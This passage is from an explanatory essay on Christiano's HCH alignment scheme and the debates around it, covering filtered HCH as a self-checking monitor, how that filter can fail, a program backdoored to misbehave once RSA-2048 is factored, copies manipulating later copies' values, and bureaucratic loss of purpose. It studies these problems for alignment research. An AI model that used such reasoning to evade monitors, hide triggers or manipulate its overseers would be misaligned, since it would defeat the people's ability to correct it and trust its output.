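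Christiano said that to prevent this, the person would have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible and avoid starting them. Being sensible would not be enough. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage it today, but he mainly hoped for progress in the theory.

A better question might be "Which plan would the manager approve if she understood all of them?" But if the copies search hard for such a plan, they may find one that is good at getting approval, whether or not it is a good plan. Yudkowsky imagined a tree large enough to run an evolutionary search for whatever its own members would approve. He expected the result to manipulate them, because people have weaknesses that such a search could exploit.

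### Does anything push the tree towards harm?

Yudkowsky mainly objected that a system made of good people need not be good. He reinterpreted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols to produce sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in this arrangement understands Chinese, but Yudkowsky thought the whole system could, even though the person did not. If the system ordered a meal in Chinese, the person inside would have no way to express their own taste in food.

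He described Christiano's tree as a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which people who each live for one day pass messages to one another without any of them seeing the overall picture. Letting them break the rules would not help much, because they could not tell which departures would do good. A copy who reads "state 5, symbol 1" could spare the clinic's manager by replying "state 5" instead of following the rules, but the copy has no reason to do so, and in another program the same reply might ruin an honest answer.

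Christiano replied that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures in the system". He wanted to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any, and repeat. He fully agreed that aligned agents could carry out unaligned optimisation, and said that if they did, his approach would be back where it started.

In the clinic example, the pressure comes from the rule that keeps whichever report has the lowest number. The same copies would do no harm if they were applying the rules of long multiplication, which supports Christiano's claim that something specific has to go wrong. The clinic example also supports Yudkowsky, because the copies' good intentions made no difference once the planner was running.

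The two mostly disagreed about whether a tree could become very capable without running processes its members do not understand. As a test case, Yudkowsky imagined copies who start the day knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He thought they might do it by operating a Turing machine that ran a powerful AI, but then they would be like an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and their values would have no effect on what it did.

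Christiano thought people could settle this by experiment, using simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He also believed that even people with only a short time to think would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky's doubts were partly about the length of the sessions. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but he wasn't sure people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

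In a later discussion, a commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, and objected that even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano replied that removing it was a goal he had not yet achieved. He listed several pressures he was still struggling with, including selection among messages and harmful aims that arise in the people themselves. He believed there were plausible ways to deal with them, but the commenter saw no serious attempt to do so.

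### A rule against running arbitrary programs

Hubinger suggested instructing the people in the tree not to run arbitrary Turing machines. This would stop copies from running a planner they had found by trial and error. The copy about to start the program has to apply the rule, because copies further down cannot tell a planner from long multiplication by looking at one step.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody sets out to run a program. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and storage. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that it is hard to build a useful system without this ability, which will almost inevitably appear unless somebody actively prevents it. A tree whose members can write instructions for one another is an obvious candidate for having it. The instruction "If the new figure is lower than the one in your notes, replace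 it and pass the notes on" could come from any office manual, but it is also the central rule of the clinic's planner.

A tree that can run any program won't necessarily run a harmful one. But designers can't make the tree safe just by removing an obvious means of running programs, such as a computer. The copies would also have to recognise a dangerous procedure written as ordinary instructions.

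The rule also doesn't address selection among convincing answers or the two innocent questions. A commenter replied to Hubinger that human society is just a group of humans too, yet it often does things the commenter could not imagine any single intelligent person deciding to do.

A strict ban would exclude some of the most useful programs, which people find by testing and do not understand. Christiano's work suggests a way to recover some of their value. Suppose a program predicts poker hands well by relying on the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The copies can extract the rule and test it without running the program. If each of 20 recorded hands is twice as likely when the rule is true as when it is false, the hands together favour the rule by about a million to one. Even if the copies initially put the odds at a thousand to one against the rule, they would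 then put them at about a thousand to one in favour. They could then use the rule in their own reasoning, where other copies can question it.

This is much harder when a program's knowledge isn't in a form that people use. Christiano considered a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program in some sense contains a lot of information about them, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". The copies would have to search for a way to translate facts about atoms into facts about people, and check each candidate against what they already knew.

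### Using the tree to check itself

Christiano also proposed that the tree check its own work. In his scheme, filtered HCH, a copy answers a question with the help of other copies as usual. Before the answer goes any further, a filter examines the transcript, which is the full record of questions, sub-questions and answers. The filter works in two steps:

1. It asks filtered HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
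2. It asks filtered HCH whether, in light of that argument, the transcript should count as problematic.

The filter repeats this check three times and goes with the majority. If the transcript is judged problematic, the copy who asked the question receives a special symbol, ⟂, instead of the answer.

The filter is also made of copies, but they treat the whole transcript as possibly deceptive, whereas the copies doing the original work rely on the answers they receive.

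In the clinic, the filter might flag that two of the reports describe the same change, and that the program selected the one the manager would not recognise. Most people would see the problem immediately once someone pointed it out, but it is hard to find among thousands of steps.

Shah worked out roughly how much this could reduce chance failures. Let ε be the chance that a piece of work becomes malicious, and suppose that a check costs k times as much as the work, so that its own chance of becoming malicious is k times as high. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and k is 100, one check fails with probability 10⁻⁴. At least two of the three fail with probability

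3 × (10⁻⁴)² × (1 − 10⁻⁴) + (10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

This is about 33 times lower than the original 10⁻⁶. The figure is conservative because it includes every failure of the filter, even when the work was sound. If the work and the filter failed independently, harmful work would get through about three times in 10¹⁴.

Three checks that each take 100 times as much work as the original task increase the work per answer about 300-fold. Checks that take more work also fail more often. On the cautious figure, the filter helps only if 3k²ε² is less than ε. With ε at 10⁻⁶, k must be below about 577. At k = 1,000, two of the three checks fail about three times in a million, which is worse than having no filter.

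### What the filter has to know

These calculations assume that a check will recognise harmful work unless it fails by chance. Christiano's argument for this is that a computation that tries to fool the filter must in some sense know why its trick should work. If the filter knows everything the computation knows, it will know about the trick.

He called this property universality, and he tried to define it in terms of trust. Let 𝔼 be our own expectations, 𝔼¹ the tree's and 𝔼² those we could reasonably attribute to the computation under inspection. The tree's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every quantity X and any information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

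𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In words, we expect X to be whatever we think the tree expects it to be, even after learning the computation's estimate. Suppose the tree gives a 90% chance that the manager would object if she saw the full record, while the planner's numbers imply 10%. If the tree dominates the planner, we should believe the tree's 90%.

The definition depends on who is judging. Christiano acknowledged that it would give us reason to expect a trick to fail, but no guarantee. He also noted that someone who selected from a large number of computations might find one that succeeded. The tree would then have to understand the selection process as well as the computation it produced. This matters a great deal if the trick was selected over 10¹⁰⁰ others.

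Understanding a computation may also take far more work than running it, though Christiano assumed that the tree would need only a modestly larger budget. A commenter gave the example of a theorem prover that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for finding results by intuition. The tree might have to work out how the prover's intuition operated before it could judge the results. If checking N sessions of work took N² sessions, k would equal N. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the filter would then stop helping once the work exceeded 577 sessions.

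Some programs don't yet have a harmful plan that a filter could find. Shah gave the deliberately silly example of a program that behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. The program isn't currently trying to trick anyone. A filter would have to check what the program would do if it learned that the number had been factored. This can be done without factoring the number, but someone has to think of doing it.

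Shah pointed out that a search for the best argument may find one that is convincing for the wrong reasons, and that universality does not rule this out. A filter very good at finding objections could block sound work because of a persuasive but mistaken objection. Christiano did not expect HCH to be universal unless designers restricted the copies to inputs they could handle sensibly, and he thought a team of restricted copies might still behave badly in unusual cases.

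Inputs that reliably cause failure are even harder to guard against. The calculation of 3 × 10⁻⁸ assumes that the checks fail independently, but all three examine the same transcript, which may contain whatever corrupted the work. If it corrupts the checks too, the majority vote gives no more protection than it does on questions that every copy gets wrong.

Christiano hoped a small filter could deal with this. The copies running a malign subcomputation are individually cooperative, so perhaps only a small part of their work would be harmful, and a tree too small to run the harmful computation could still detect that part. Shah said he particularly did not understand this step. The clinic's planner needs thousands of copies, so a filter of fifty copies could not run it by accident. But those fifty would have to find the four numbers that mattered and work out what they stood for in far fewer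 sessions than the planner used. A small filter also offers no protection against a threat like Udell's, which needs only one reader.

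## A person who deliberates for a million sessions

A person who thinks about a question for long enough may reach an answer they would have hated at the start, even if no copy made a mistake or misled anyone. A filter can search a transcript for tricks, but it has much less to look for when every step is an honest change of mind.

The clearest case is Kosoy's chain of a million sessions. Each copy asks the next for the best thoughts from a chain one session shorter, then improves them. The root reads the question first but adds its own thinking only after all the other copies have finished.

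With two-week sessions, the chain adds up to about 38,000 years of work.

### What one session hands to the next

Only text passes from one copy to the next in the chain, whereas one person thinking for 38,000 years would also carry their memory, skills and moods from each day to the next. A copy might read "Three attempts to prove this from symmetry failed" and believe it, but lack the feel for the problem that earlier copies got from making those attempts. Kosoy accepted that learning a result from text takes more effort than remembering how you found it, and that some intuitions are hard to put into words, but she thought this was only an overhead.

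The overhead grows with the notes. A copy who reads 50 pages an hour, eight hours a day, for half of a two-week session gets through 2,800 pages. If each session adds one page, then after session 2,800 copies can no longer read all the notes in that time, and more than 99% of the chain is still to come. Labels would let them look up old pages, but they would need a summary to know which pages matter. If a copy drops an early objection from the summary, the objection stays in the archive, but perhaps nobody ever reads it again.

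Forgetting has advantages too. Someone who lived for 38,000 years would accumulate boredom, grudges and grief, and might stop caring about the question. Each copy in the chain starts as rested and interested as the person was when copied.

### Strain, and the news that one is a copy

A single session can still go badly. The copy spends two weeks without friends or family, working on a question that may seem extremely important. Some people would enjoy this, but others would be sleeping badly and expecting disaster by the second week. Shorter sessions reduce the strain, but a larger share of the time goes to reading notes. If the notes take five days to read, a two-week session leaves nine days for new thinking and a six-day session leaves one. Doing the same amount of thinking in six-day sessions would take nine times as many handovers.

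Copies also have to know roughly what they are, because they can't use the machine sensibly without knowing who answers their questions. A copy remembers a home, a partner and plans for the weekend, then realises that somebody else will have that weekend and that their own session ends when they hand in their answer. They might accept this calmly, refuse to work, or use the answer to beg its reader for more time. They might also decide that the arrangement is cruel and write an answer designed to end it. Designers should worry especially about that last reaction, because a decent person could have it for good reasons.

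Starting each session afresh does not help with this shock. Someone who lived with the news for a year would probably get used to it, but each of the million copies in the chain faces it for the first time. If one copy in a hundred reacts badly enough to spoil their session, 10,000 sessions are spoiled. If the person always reacts this way, every session is spoiled, and no vote among copies can correct the problem.

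Preparation might help more. The designers could explain everything before they make the copies, give the person months to come to terms with it, and have them rehearse by working alone for two weeks. Every copy would then start with that preparation. But unlike a copy, the person would go home after the rehearsal.

### Values that move a little at a time

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai saw no reason to expect people's values to be free of this weakness, and worried that even well-meaning AI systems might corrupt them by accident. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that is "safe" only because it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs. A kind neighbour has passed many tests of kindness, but probably none about what we owe to trillions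 of people who do not exist yet, and a chain of a million sessions could easily reach questions like that.

Stuart Armstrong described in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) how a person's values could change without an attacker. A person's preferences contradict one another and have gaps. Someone who has to act on them resolves the contradictions through their own choices, and Armstrong expected chance to decide many of those choices. An extreme utilitarian might discard either pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Another person might lose a value because they didn't happen to think of it when it mattered. Someone who endorses friendship without defining it in enough detail may bring about a world where an empty ritual has replaced it.

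Armstrong was criticising iterated amplification, which produces a series of trained systems, and he compared that series to "a random walk in the space of minds". Each step passes an imperfect local test, but nothing steers the series towards a good destination. His point about contradictory values applies equally to perfect copies.

One reply to his post was that the copies only have to be corrigible, which doesn't require them to work out the user's values. Christiano wrote that he did not immediately see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem for this approach. That seems right when the user asks how to design a bridge, but it is less reassuring when the user asks what they ought to value, because the copies can't help without taking a position on the contradictions in those values.

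Resetting the person each session provides some protection, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose the person thinks that well-off people should give 10% of their income to strangers. Every copy starts with this view, reads the notes and settles on a figure somewhere between the two. They then think of one more argument for giving, which adds one percentage point. If w is the weight that copies put on the notes, a recommendation of x% becomes

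(1 − w) × 10 + wx + 1

after the next session. Over many sessions it approaches 10 + 1/(1 − w).

| Weight on the notes (w) | Eventual recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 100%, the most anyone can give |

The reset limits drift only to the extent that copies trust their first reaction over the notes, and it limits progress in the same way. Copies who give the notes half the weight never get past 12%, even if the arguments for giving more are excellent. Copies who give the notes 99% of the weight reach 100% after about 230 sessions, although none of them raised the figure by more than one point. Short sessions can remove tiredness and bad moods, but they don't correct gradual drift in the notes unless copies are willing to disagree with what the notes say.

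A copy who notices the drift could also do damage by trying to stop it. Armstrong imagined himself at an early stage, satisfied with his own judgement but distrustful of the people who would later work with more powerful helpers. In this scenario, he decides to manipulate them in what he considers the right direction, so he looks for phrases that will persuade them and tests some of his methods on himself. He need not be selfish, and might believe this was morally required. Armstrong thought that someone whose faith, political loyalties or self-image were under threat might do the same. In HCH the later readers are all copies of the same person, so a copy who finds a phrase that works on themselves has good reason to expect it to work on the rest.

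### The same arguments in a different order

Drift would matter less if deliberation led to the same values whatever path it took. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, such as a version with all the relevant information. Carlsmith doubts that there is only one such version. Two versions could learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, yet end up with very different values because they did so in a different order.

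A perfect Bayesian would not have this problem, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. But people also reject claims that conflict with what they already accept. One of Carlsmith's examples is a man with three beliefs:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
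- There is no morally relevant difference between these cases.

At least one of the three claims must be false. If each copy in a chain considers one claim and accepts it unless it contradicts the notes, the chain will reject whichever claim comes last. Of the six possible orders, two lead to the conclusion that buying the suit is wrong, two to the conclusion that the cases differ, and two to the conclusion that one may let a child drown to save a suit.

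Carlsmith's man would give up the third belief if he had to choose. A chain that reconsidered all three together would therefore reach the same answer in any order, as long as his preference stayed the same. But that preference may depend on what he has been reading. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagined how repeated reflection might transform his own values. One reader objected that somebody has to decide what the person learns and when. This reader might care more about other people after a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories about people treating one another badly.

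Unlike a single person, HCH can test whether the order of the arguments affects its conclusion. The root can start several chains from the same point, give each one the arguments in a different order and compare the results. Twenty arguments have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the root can only try a sample. But if one order in twenty led to a different conclusion, a random sample of a hundred would include at least one such order more than 99% of the time.

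If the chains disagree, the root knows that the answer depends on order but still has to choose one. The root may at least be able to rule some answers out. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If none of the plausible ones would, spending his life that way would be a mistake, whatever else they disagreed about. The tree is therefore more useful for rejecting terrible plans than for choosing between two attractive ones.

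### Philosophical luck

A hundred chains can also agree because they share a bad starting point. Steiner thought this was a serious problem for questions that require philosophical progress. Copies who all start in the same unproductive frame of mind will divide the problem to fit that frame and interpret the answers to fit it too. Two weeks gives them little time to escape it, since people have rarely made much philosophical progress in that time.

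The person might spend 30% of their days convinced that every moral question comes down to following rules. If they lived for centuries, they would move in and out of this conviction and could compare what they wrote on different days. But if the designers copy them on one of those days, every session begins with the conviction. Using copies from ten unrelated days would help a lot, because the chance of all ten falling on such days is about six in a million. But it would not help with a conviction the person has held since childhood.

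The person could try to escape by having copies look for any argument that might transform their outlook. Steiner expected this search to return attractors to the root instead of the truth. Attractors are the ideas that people find easiest to absorb and pass on, and the copies would find more of them the more widely they searched. He thought this significantly limited how far a tree could safely search for arguments to change its person's mind about subjective matters. He concluded that HCH is highly subject to "philosophical luck".

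Human philosophy also depends on luck, but a philosopher who spends a lifetime on a bad idea leaves behind colleagues and students who don't share it. The mixed group that Kosoy suggested would give the tree some such critics.

### When a changed mind counts as growth

*Mahatma Armstrong* shows how hard it can be to tell a good change of mind from a bad one. Armstrong starts by wanting to be more altruistic. Over seven successive versions of himself, his concern expands from sentient creatures to all living things and eventually to objects, because he finds no sharp boundary at which to stop. Armstrong said in the discussion that the example was purely illustrative.

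Yudkowsky imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of how reflection should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In cousin_it's continuation of the scene, the human admits he is not smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe. Other readers disagreed about where the sequence goes wrong. One blamed the first step, because "more altruism" was too vague a wish to preserve anyone's values. Another blamed the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons.

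Lukas Gloor argued that an alarming conclusion proves very little. He compared the alarm to that of an 18th-century white man who refuses to support rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor thought that the first Armstrong should have no say in the final result until he had gone through all the arguments, since his present values might imply something even more absurd. He agreed that this particular sequence was ridiculous, but he objected to the reasoning at each step, not to the conclusion. Another reader compared Armstrong to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and set out to find a safe solution to "the problem of growing up".

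Carlsmith's example of a novel makes the opposite worry harder to dismiss. The novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He might call that brainwashing today, but he would call it insight after reading the book. Carlsmith considered a test of whether the persuasion would have worked with any content. This rules out a speaker who can convince people of anything, but it also counts against a person's love of their home town, since they would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. The test doesn't rule out the novel, because the novel's effect depends on its content.

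Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms, but cousin_it felt that reflection is the dangerous part and instincts are the safety check. A grand theory of society may predict that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, while a person instinctively feels that killing so many people is wrong. If cousin_it is right, resets are valuable because each new copy reads the theory with the person's original instincts. Someone who had lived with the theory for a thousand years might have reasoned those instincts away. But resets would also restore the 18th-century man's strong instincts every time.

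One commenter suggested that a person's present self should approve each change to their values after seeing everything the change would lead to. This would stop Armstrong before he reached the rocks, but the commenter admitted it would also keep a committed racist racist forever. As a compromise, he proposed allowing only two or three steps away from the present self at first and letting the person change that limit later. Each new set of values has to be compared with the original person's, because a copy who only checked for large changes from one session to the next would have approved all 230 steps in the charitable giving example.

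The last copy in the chain can't settle the matter by approving the result. Carlsmith argued that such approval is too easy to get, because someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about making paperclips could probably also make that person regard the process as seeing the light. Adding independent checks raises the problem of how much checking is enough. Ten copies could think about every step for a thousand years before allowing it, but Carlsmith saw no reason to stop at ten copies instead of a hundred, or at a thousand years instead of a billion.

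Armstrong proposed looking at the results of many chains. If ten trillion sets of starting values led to only a thousand outcomes, he would conclude that the process was flawed, because it would be determining the outcome more than the person's values were. A commenter replied that there may be far fewer good outcomes than sets of starting values.

Christiano has made fairly modest claims for idealized deliberation. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) outlines a precise version of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

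In a later reply to Carlsmith, he recommended "little baby steps", each of which endorses the next. People struggling to avert a catastrophe could reasonably trust a version of themselves who was free of that danger to decide what to improve next. He thought this would work well for the most obvious and urgent problems, and then lose much of its value. Even the simplest step involves a value judgement, because a person has conflicting desires, which different ways of reflecting will balance differently.

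Carlsmith thinks nobody has to obey their idealized self. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that he might turn out, on reflection, to be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, along with whatever had produced it. A user of HCH could likewise treat the root's answer as advice from someone who has thought about the question for much longer.

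A million sessions could produce advice that the user cannot follow. Carlsmith imagined a vastly more intelligent version of himself whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. This other self warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The advice from a million sessions could be just as strange, with notes that would take the user several lifetimes to read. Armstrong found a much shorter process more plausible. He could imagine that a person with about ten rounds of amplification behind them would be better than him at working out what humans value, and that people could then use the result to design a safe system.

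## A hierarchy that loses sight of the question

A tree can also fail on a practical question that has little to do with anyone's values. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to go wrong for the same reasons large organisations do. He based this mostly on working in and around organisations as they tried to grow. He presented his fullest attack as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder, but the argument doesn't depend on the rhetoric.

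### One question, four levels down

Suppose a town council asks the tree how to stop Mill Street from flooding. The street runs beside a river, so the root asks the copies below it about a flood wall, and they divide up the work.

| Copy | Question received | Why the copy above asked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How high must a wall be to keep the river out of Mill Street? | The root assumes that the river causes the floods |
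| 2 | How high will the river rise in the worst flood of the next 50 years? | The wall has to be higher than the water |
| 3 | What is the most rain to expect in one day over the next 50 years? | River records cover 20 years, but rain records cover 90 |
| 4 | Which of the town's two old rain gauges was more accurate? | Their readings differ by 5 millimetres |

Copy 4 reads the notebooks of the people who looked after the gauges. One of them wrote on several wet days that water was coming up through the drains in Mill Street while the river was well below its banks. Copy 4 also learns that one gauge stood under a tree, and reports only that the other was more accurate. Copy 3 returns a rainfall figure, copy 2 a river height and copy 1 a wall height, and the root recommends a wall two metres high. All four copies answered their questions correctly, but the street will keep flooding, and the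 wall may stop the water from running off into the river.

The root settled on the river before anyone had looked at the evidence, and every question below rested on that assumption. Wentworth considers the top of the tree especially vulnerable to this, because only the root can notice if its questions don't convey what is wanted. The council's own words may also mislead the root. Perhaps the council mainly wants the shops to be able to get insurance, which might not require stopping every flood. Wentworth says that a problem put into English is already a stand-in for the real problem. He points out that a software team may build the wrong thing even when a manager explains the whole task in reasonable detail, without dividing it up.

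The question about the gauges mattered only because the answer would help someone design a wall. The notebooks showed that a wall was useless, so the question no longer mattered. But the only copy who read them didn't know that anybody was planning a wall.

A more careful root might give the whole question to a second group of copies. Suppose this group finds the notebooks and replies in half a page that the drains are to blame, while the first group sends twelve pages of flood statistics. The root hasn't read the notebooks or the rainfall records, because the point of delegating was to avoid reading them. Wentworth argues that it is hard to tell who has done a good job without some of the background knowledge the job required. The root could ask another copy to judge, but somebody who can't tell real expertise from an impressive imitation may not recognise a good judge either.

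Wentworth compares this to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the deal is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who was also a legal expert to write a better contract than the two together. The copies have an advantage over the owner, because a judge in the tree can spend a whole session reading the notebooks. That would be enough to settle the question about the drains, but not to learn a subject that takes years.

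### Why work is hard to divide

Wentworth's main explanation is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface here is a way of dividing a problem so that people working on one part need to know little about the others. Wentworth thinks people are bad at finding new interfaces, and says anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money.

A commenter who had designed complex devices in teams of about ten agreed. The members had to explain things to one another constantly, until they all understood much of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when someone realised the customer needed something slightly different. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

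There are many exceptions, including production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products, which divide work well. Another commenter pointed out that groups achieve things that individuals cannot, often by having different people work on different parts, even if each additional person contributes less than the last. But a company can choose products that suit a production line, whereas a tree that has to solve whatever problem it receives needs a way to divide nearly any problem. A single essential part that nobody can divide may spoil the answer.

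### Older accounts of the same failure

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Lost Purposes* describes a person who needs to open their car door so they can drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. If they learn that the supermarket has no chocolate, they no longer have a reason to open the door. In a large organisation, someone may be paid for each time they open a car door, because that is easy to measure, and may not care whether anyone reaches the supermarket. One of the real-world examples the essay gives is a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes.

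He thinks each link between an action and its purpose loses both information and incentive. Copies who share a goal should keep most of the incentive. Copy 4 isn't paid by the notebook and would have been glad to mention the drains, but each level lost information about why the question mattered.

Yudkowsky also says he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. The copies at the bottom of an HCH tree don't remember making the plan, even though the same person makes every plan in the tree. They are closer to the student in Yudkowsky's swordfight example, who learned from someone else when to parry and may not recognise when parrying is a mistake.

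In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described a related process, which he called the displacement of goals. An organisation needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to respect the rules. Over time, the officials come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, and they cope badly with cases the rule-makers did not foresee. A copy who works for one day has no career in which to develop this attachment. But the problem could still arise if the tree's designers give the person a long rulebook, or if each copy inherits procedures from earlier copies and follows them out of respect.

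### Would shared goals be enough?

Some faults of organisations come from members who want different things. A department head may exaggerate a project's importance to get a larger budget, or hide a mistake to get promoted. Wentworth suggested that managers might hire too few coordinators because coordinators would compete with them for influence. A copy who stops existing at the end of the session has no budget or promotion to seek, so HCH should avoid most of these faults.

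Dai thought this difference could be very important. Economic theories of why large firms exist and where markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests. He argued that if everyone shared the same interests, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear, and it would be puzzling why people work in large hierarchies rather than as independent contractors. He also pointed out that human organisations have to economise on people, whereas HCH can add coordinators freely.

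Wentworth had read some of the same research but drew a different lesson. He thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out how much each contribution helped or harmed the result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but Wentworth thought providing information was at least as important.

Suppose the council builds the wall, Mill Street floods again, and a new tree investigates. It checks the gauges, the rainfall, the river height and the wall height, and finds no mistakes. A scheme that gave more trust to copies whose answers proved accurate would give all four copies the top rating. The root chose the wrong question, and someone could discover that only by comparing the whole plan with what happened.

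Ben Pace, who helps run the forum where this discussion took place, defended Wentworth's point with two examples from his own life. Early in the covid pandemic, his household spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as putting takeaway food in the oven for 20 minutes. They later replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Someone invited to a dinner that carried 30 microcovids could pay the house $30 or decide that the dinner wasn't worth it. The housemates trusted one another to report their risks honestly, so they used the charge to see how much risk their plans posed to the others, not to catch cheats. It greatly reduced the time they spent negotiating.

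Pace's colleagues also sometimes name a price when one asks another to stay late for a meeting or move desks. He said they did this mainly because it is hard to know how much a favour helps one person and inconveniences the other, even when both want the same thing. Sometimes a colleague asked for far more than he expected, and he learned of a drawback he had not thought of.

Copies could use prices in a similar way. Under Ought's budgets, each copy has a limited number of consultations. Suppose copy 1 decides that removing a centimetre of error from the river height is worth 20 consultations. Copy 2 works out that each extra millimetre of rain raises the river by 0.4 centimetres, so it tells copy 3 that a millimetre is worth 8 consultations. The gauges differ by 5 millimetres, so copy 3 offers copy 4 at most 40 consultations to settle which is right. Copy 4 now knows not to use 500, even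 though it hasn't heard of the wall. But the wall was useless, so the correct price was zero. Copy 4 couldn't learn this from the price, because a price reflects only the beliefs of whoever set it.

Dai accepted that prices are useful between people who share a goal. He added that selfish people distort prices in their own favour, which prevents some trades that would have benefited both sides. He also doubted that the effort of communicating was a serious problem when labour is free. Although he was sceptical of HCH, he thought Wentworth still hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

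Wentworth's evidence was that coordination problems appear even where people mostly share a goal. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of these problems, even though the people there generally weren't trying to take undue credit. He also described government intelligence as a bureaucracy much like HCH, since it exists to inform the person at the top, and said such organisations were no less dysfunctional than others.

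He also expected some defensive habits to survive in the copies. People reflexively play down evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that would probably prove them wrong, and blame someone else's part of the work when a result is bad. A copy could do all of this without any selfish plan. Answers whose weak points are hidden may also be more likely to reach the root, because of the same selection among messages that worried Christiano.

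This evidence makes it hard to believe that good intentions would solve everything. It is weaker evidence about how badly a tree would do, because a tree, unlike a start-up, could add a thousand people to check one report.

### Wasteful but sound

Joe Collman, another participant in these discussions, thought that Wentworth had mostly shown that HCH would be inefficient. The tree could devote more than 99% of its effort to avoiding mistakes. The root could pass on a hard question undivided to something like a scientific community, in which some teams try different approaches and others criticise or summarise their work. Each copy could ask about anything ambiguous and follow labels back to earlier questions for context. If the copies still couldn't answer, Collman saw no strong reason to expect a wrong or misaligned answer rather than an admission of their limits and some helpful suggestions.

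If copy 4 had received the questions above it, starting with the council's, the remark about the drains would have stood out immediately, and that would have saved Mill Street. Passing down this context adds little reading time, even in a large tree. If each of ten levels added half a page of explanation, a copy at the bottom would have five pages to read, which takes about six minutes at 50 pages an hour.

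Sometimes a copy also has to know what is happening in other branches, such as when the solution to a laser problem is a different algorithm. Suppose each copy asks ten sub-questions, and a copy at the tenth level needs two pages about every sub-question asked along the path from the root. That copy would have to read 200 pages, which would take four hours. A tree that limits its members to ten everyday words could not pass on this much information, so the protection against dangerous messages makes the loss of context worse.

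Repeating the work helps too. If one copy in 20 would think of the drains, and the root gives the question to 100 independent teams, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one team mentions them. But on average only five teams will, so the wall would still win a majority vote. The root has to read the reasons and recognise that the minority is right. That is fairly easy here, because someone can check the river's level on the days when the street flooded.

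Wentworth replied that this was a problem of capability as well as efficiency, because more labour does not help a root who can't recognise the right answer. Refusing to guess has a similar limitation, since it protects the tree only when someone knows that something is missing. Copy 4 had no doubts about the gauges, and so had no reason to refuse.

Wentworth also complained that whenever somebody finds a problem with HCH, its defenders say the people in the tree can do something about it. These replies amount to a long unwritten list of things the people must remember to do, and he wanted to see the list in advance. The root could ask the tree to write it, but those copies would also need to know what to ask, and he saw no reason to expect the process to end with a complete list. Watching the tree at work would not reveal the gaps either, because someone who doesn't know the right questions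 cannot see that the tree has failed to ask them.

Collman answered that the tree includes a person because the list is unwritten, and that designers who could write it all down probably wouldn't need one. He imagined a hand-picked team instead of a single person, and was fairly confident that they would find good answers to these problems with a couple of weeks and access to their own HCH. He accepted that "pretty confident" was not good enough, but thought nobody could honestly promise more about a scheme that relies on humans.

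Wentworth admitted that his argument also applies to ordinary human thinking, since people cannot check their own reasoning for questions that never occur to them. He therefore made an exception for a simulation of people thinking in their normal way for a long time, which would do as well as the people themselves would have. Any departure from this, including HCH, has to be judged by whether it makes people more likely to overlook something.

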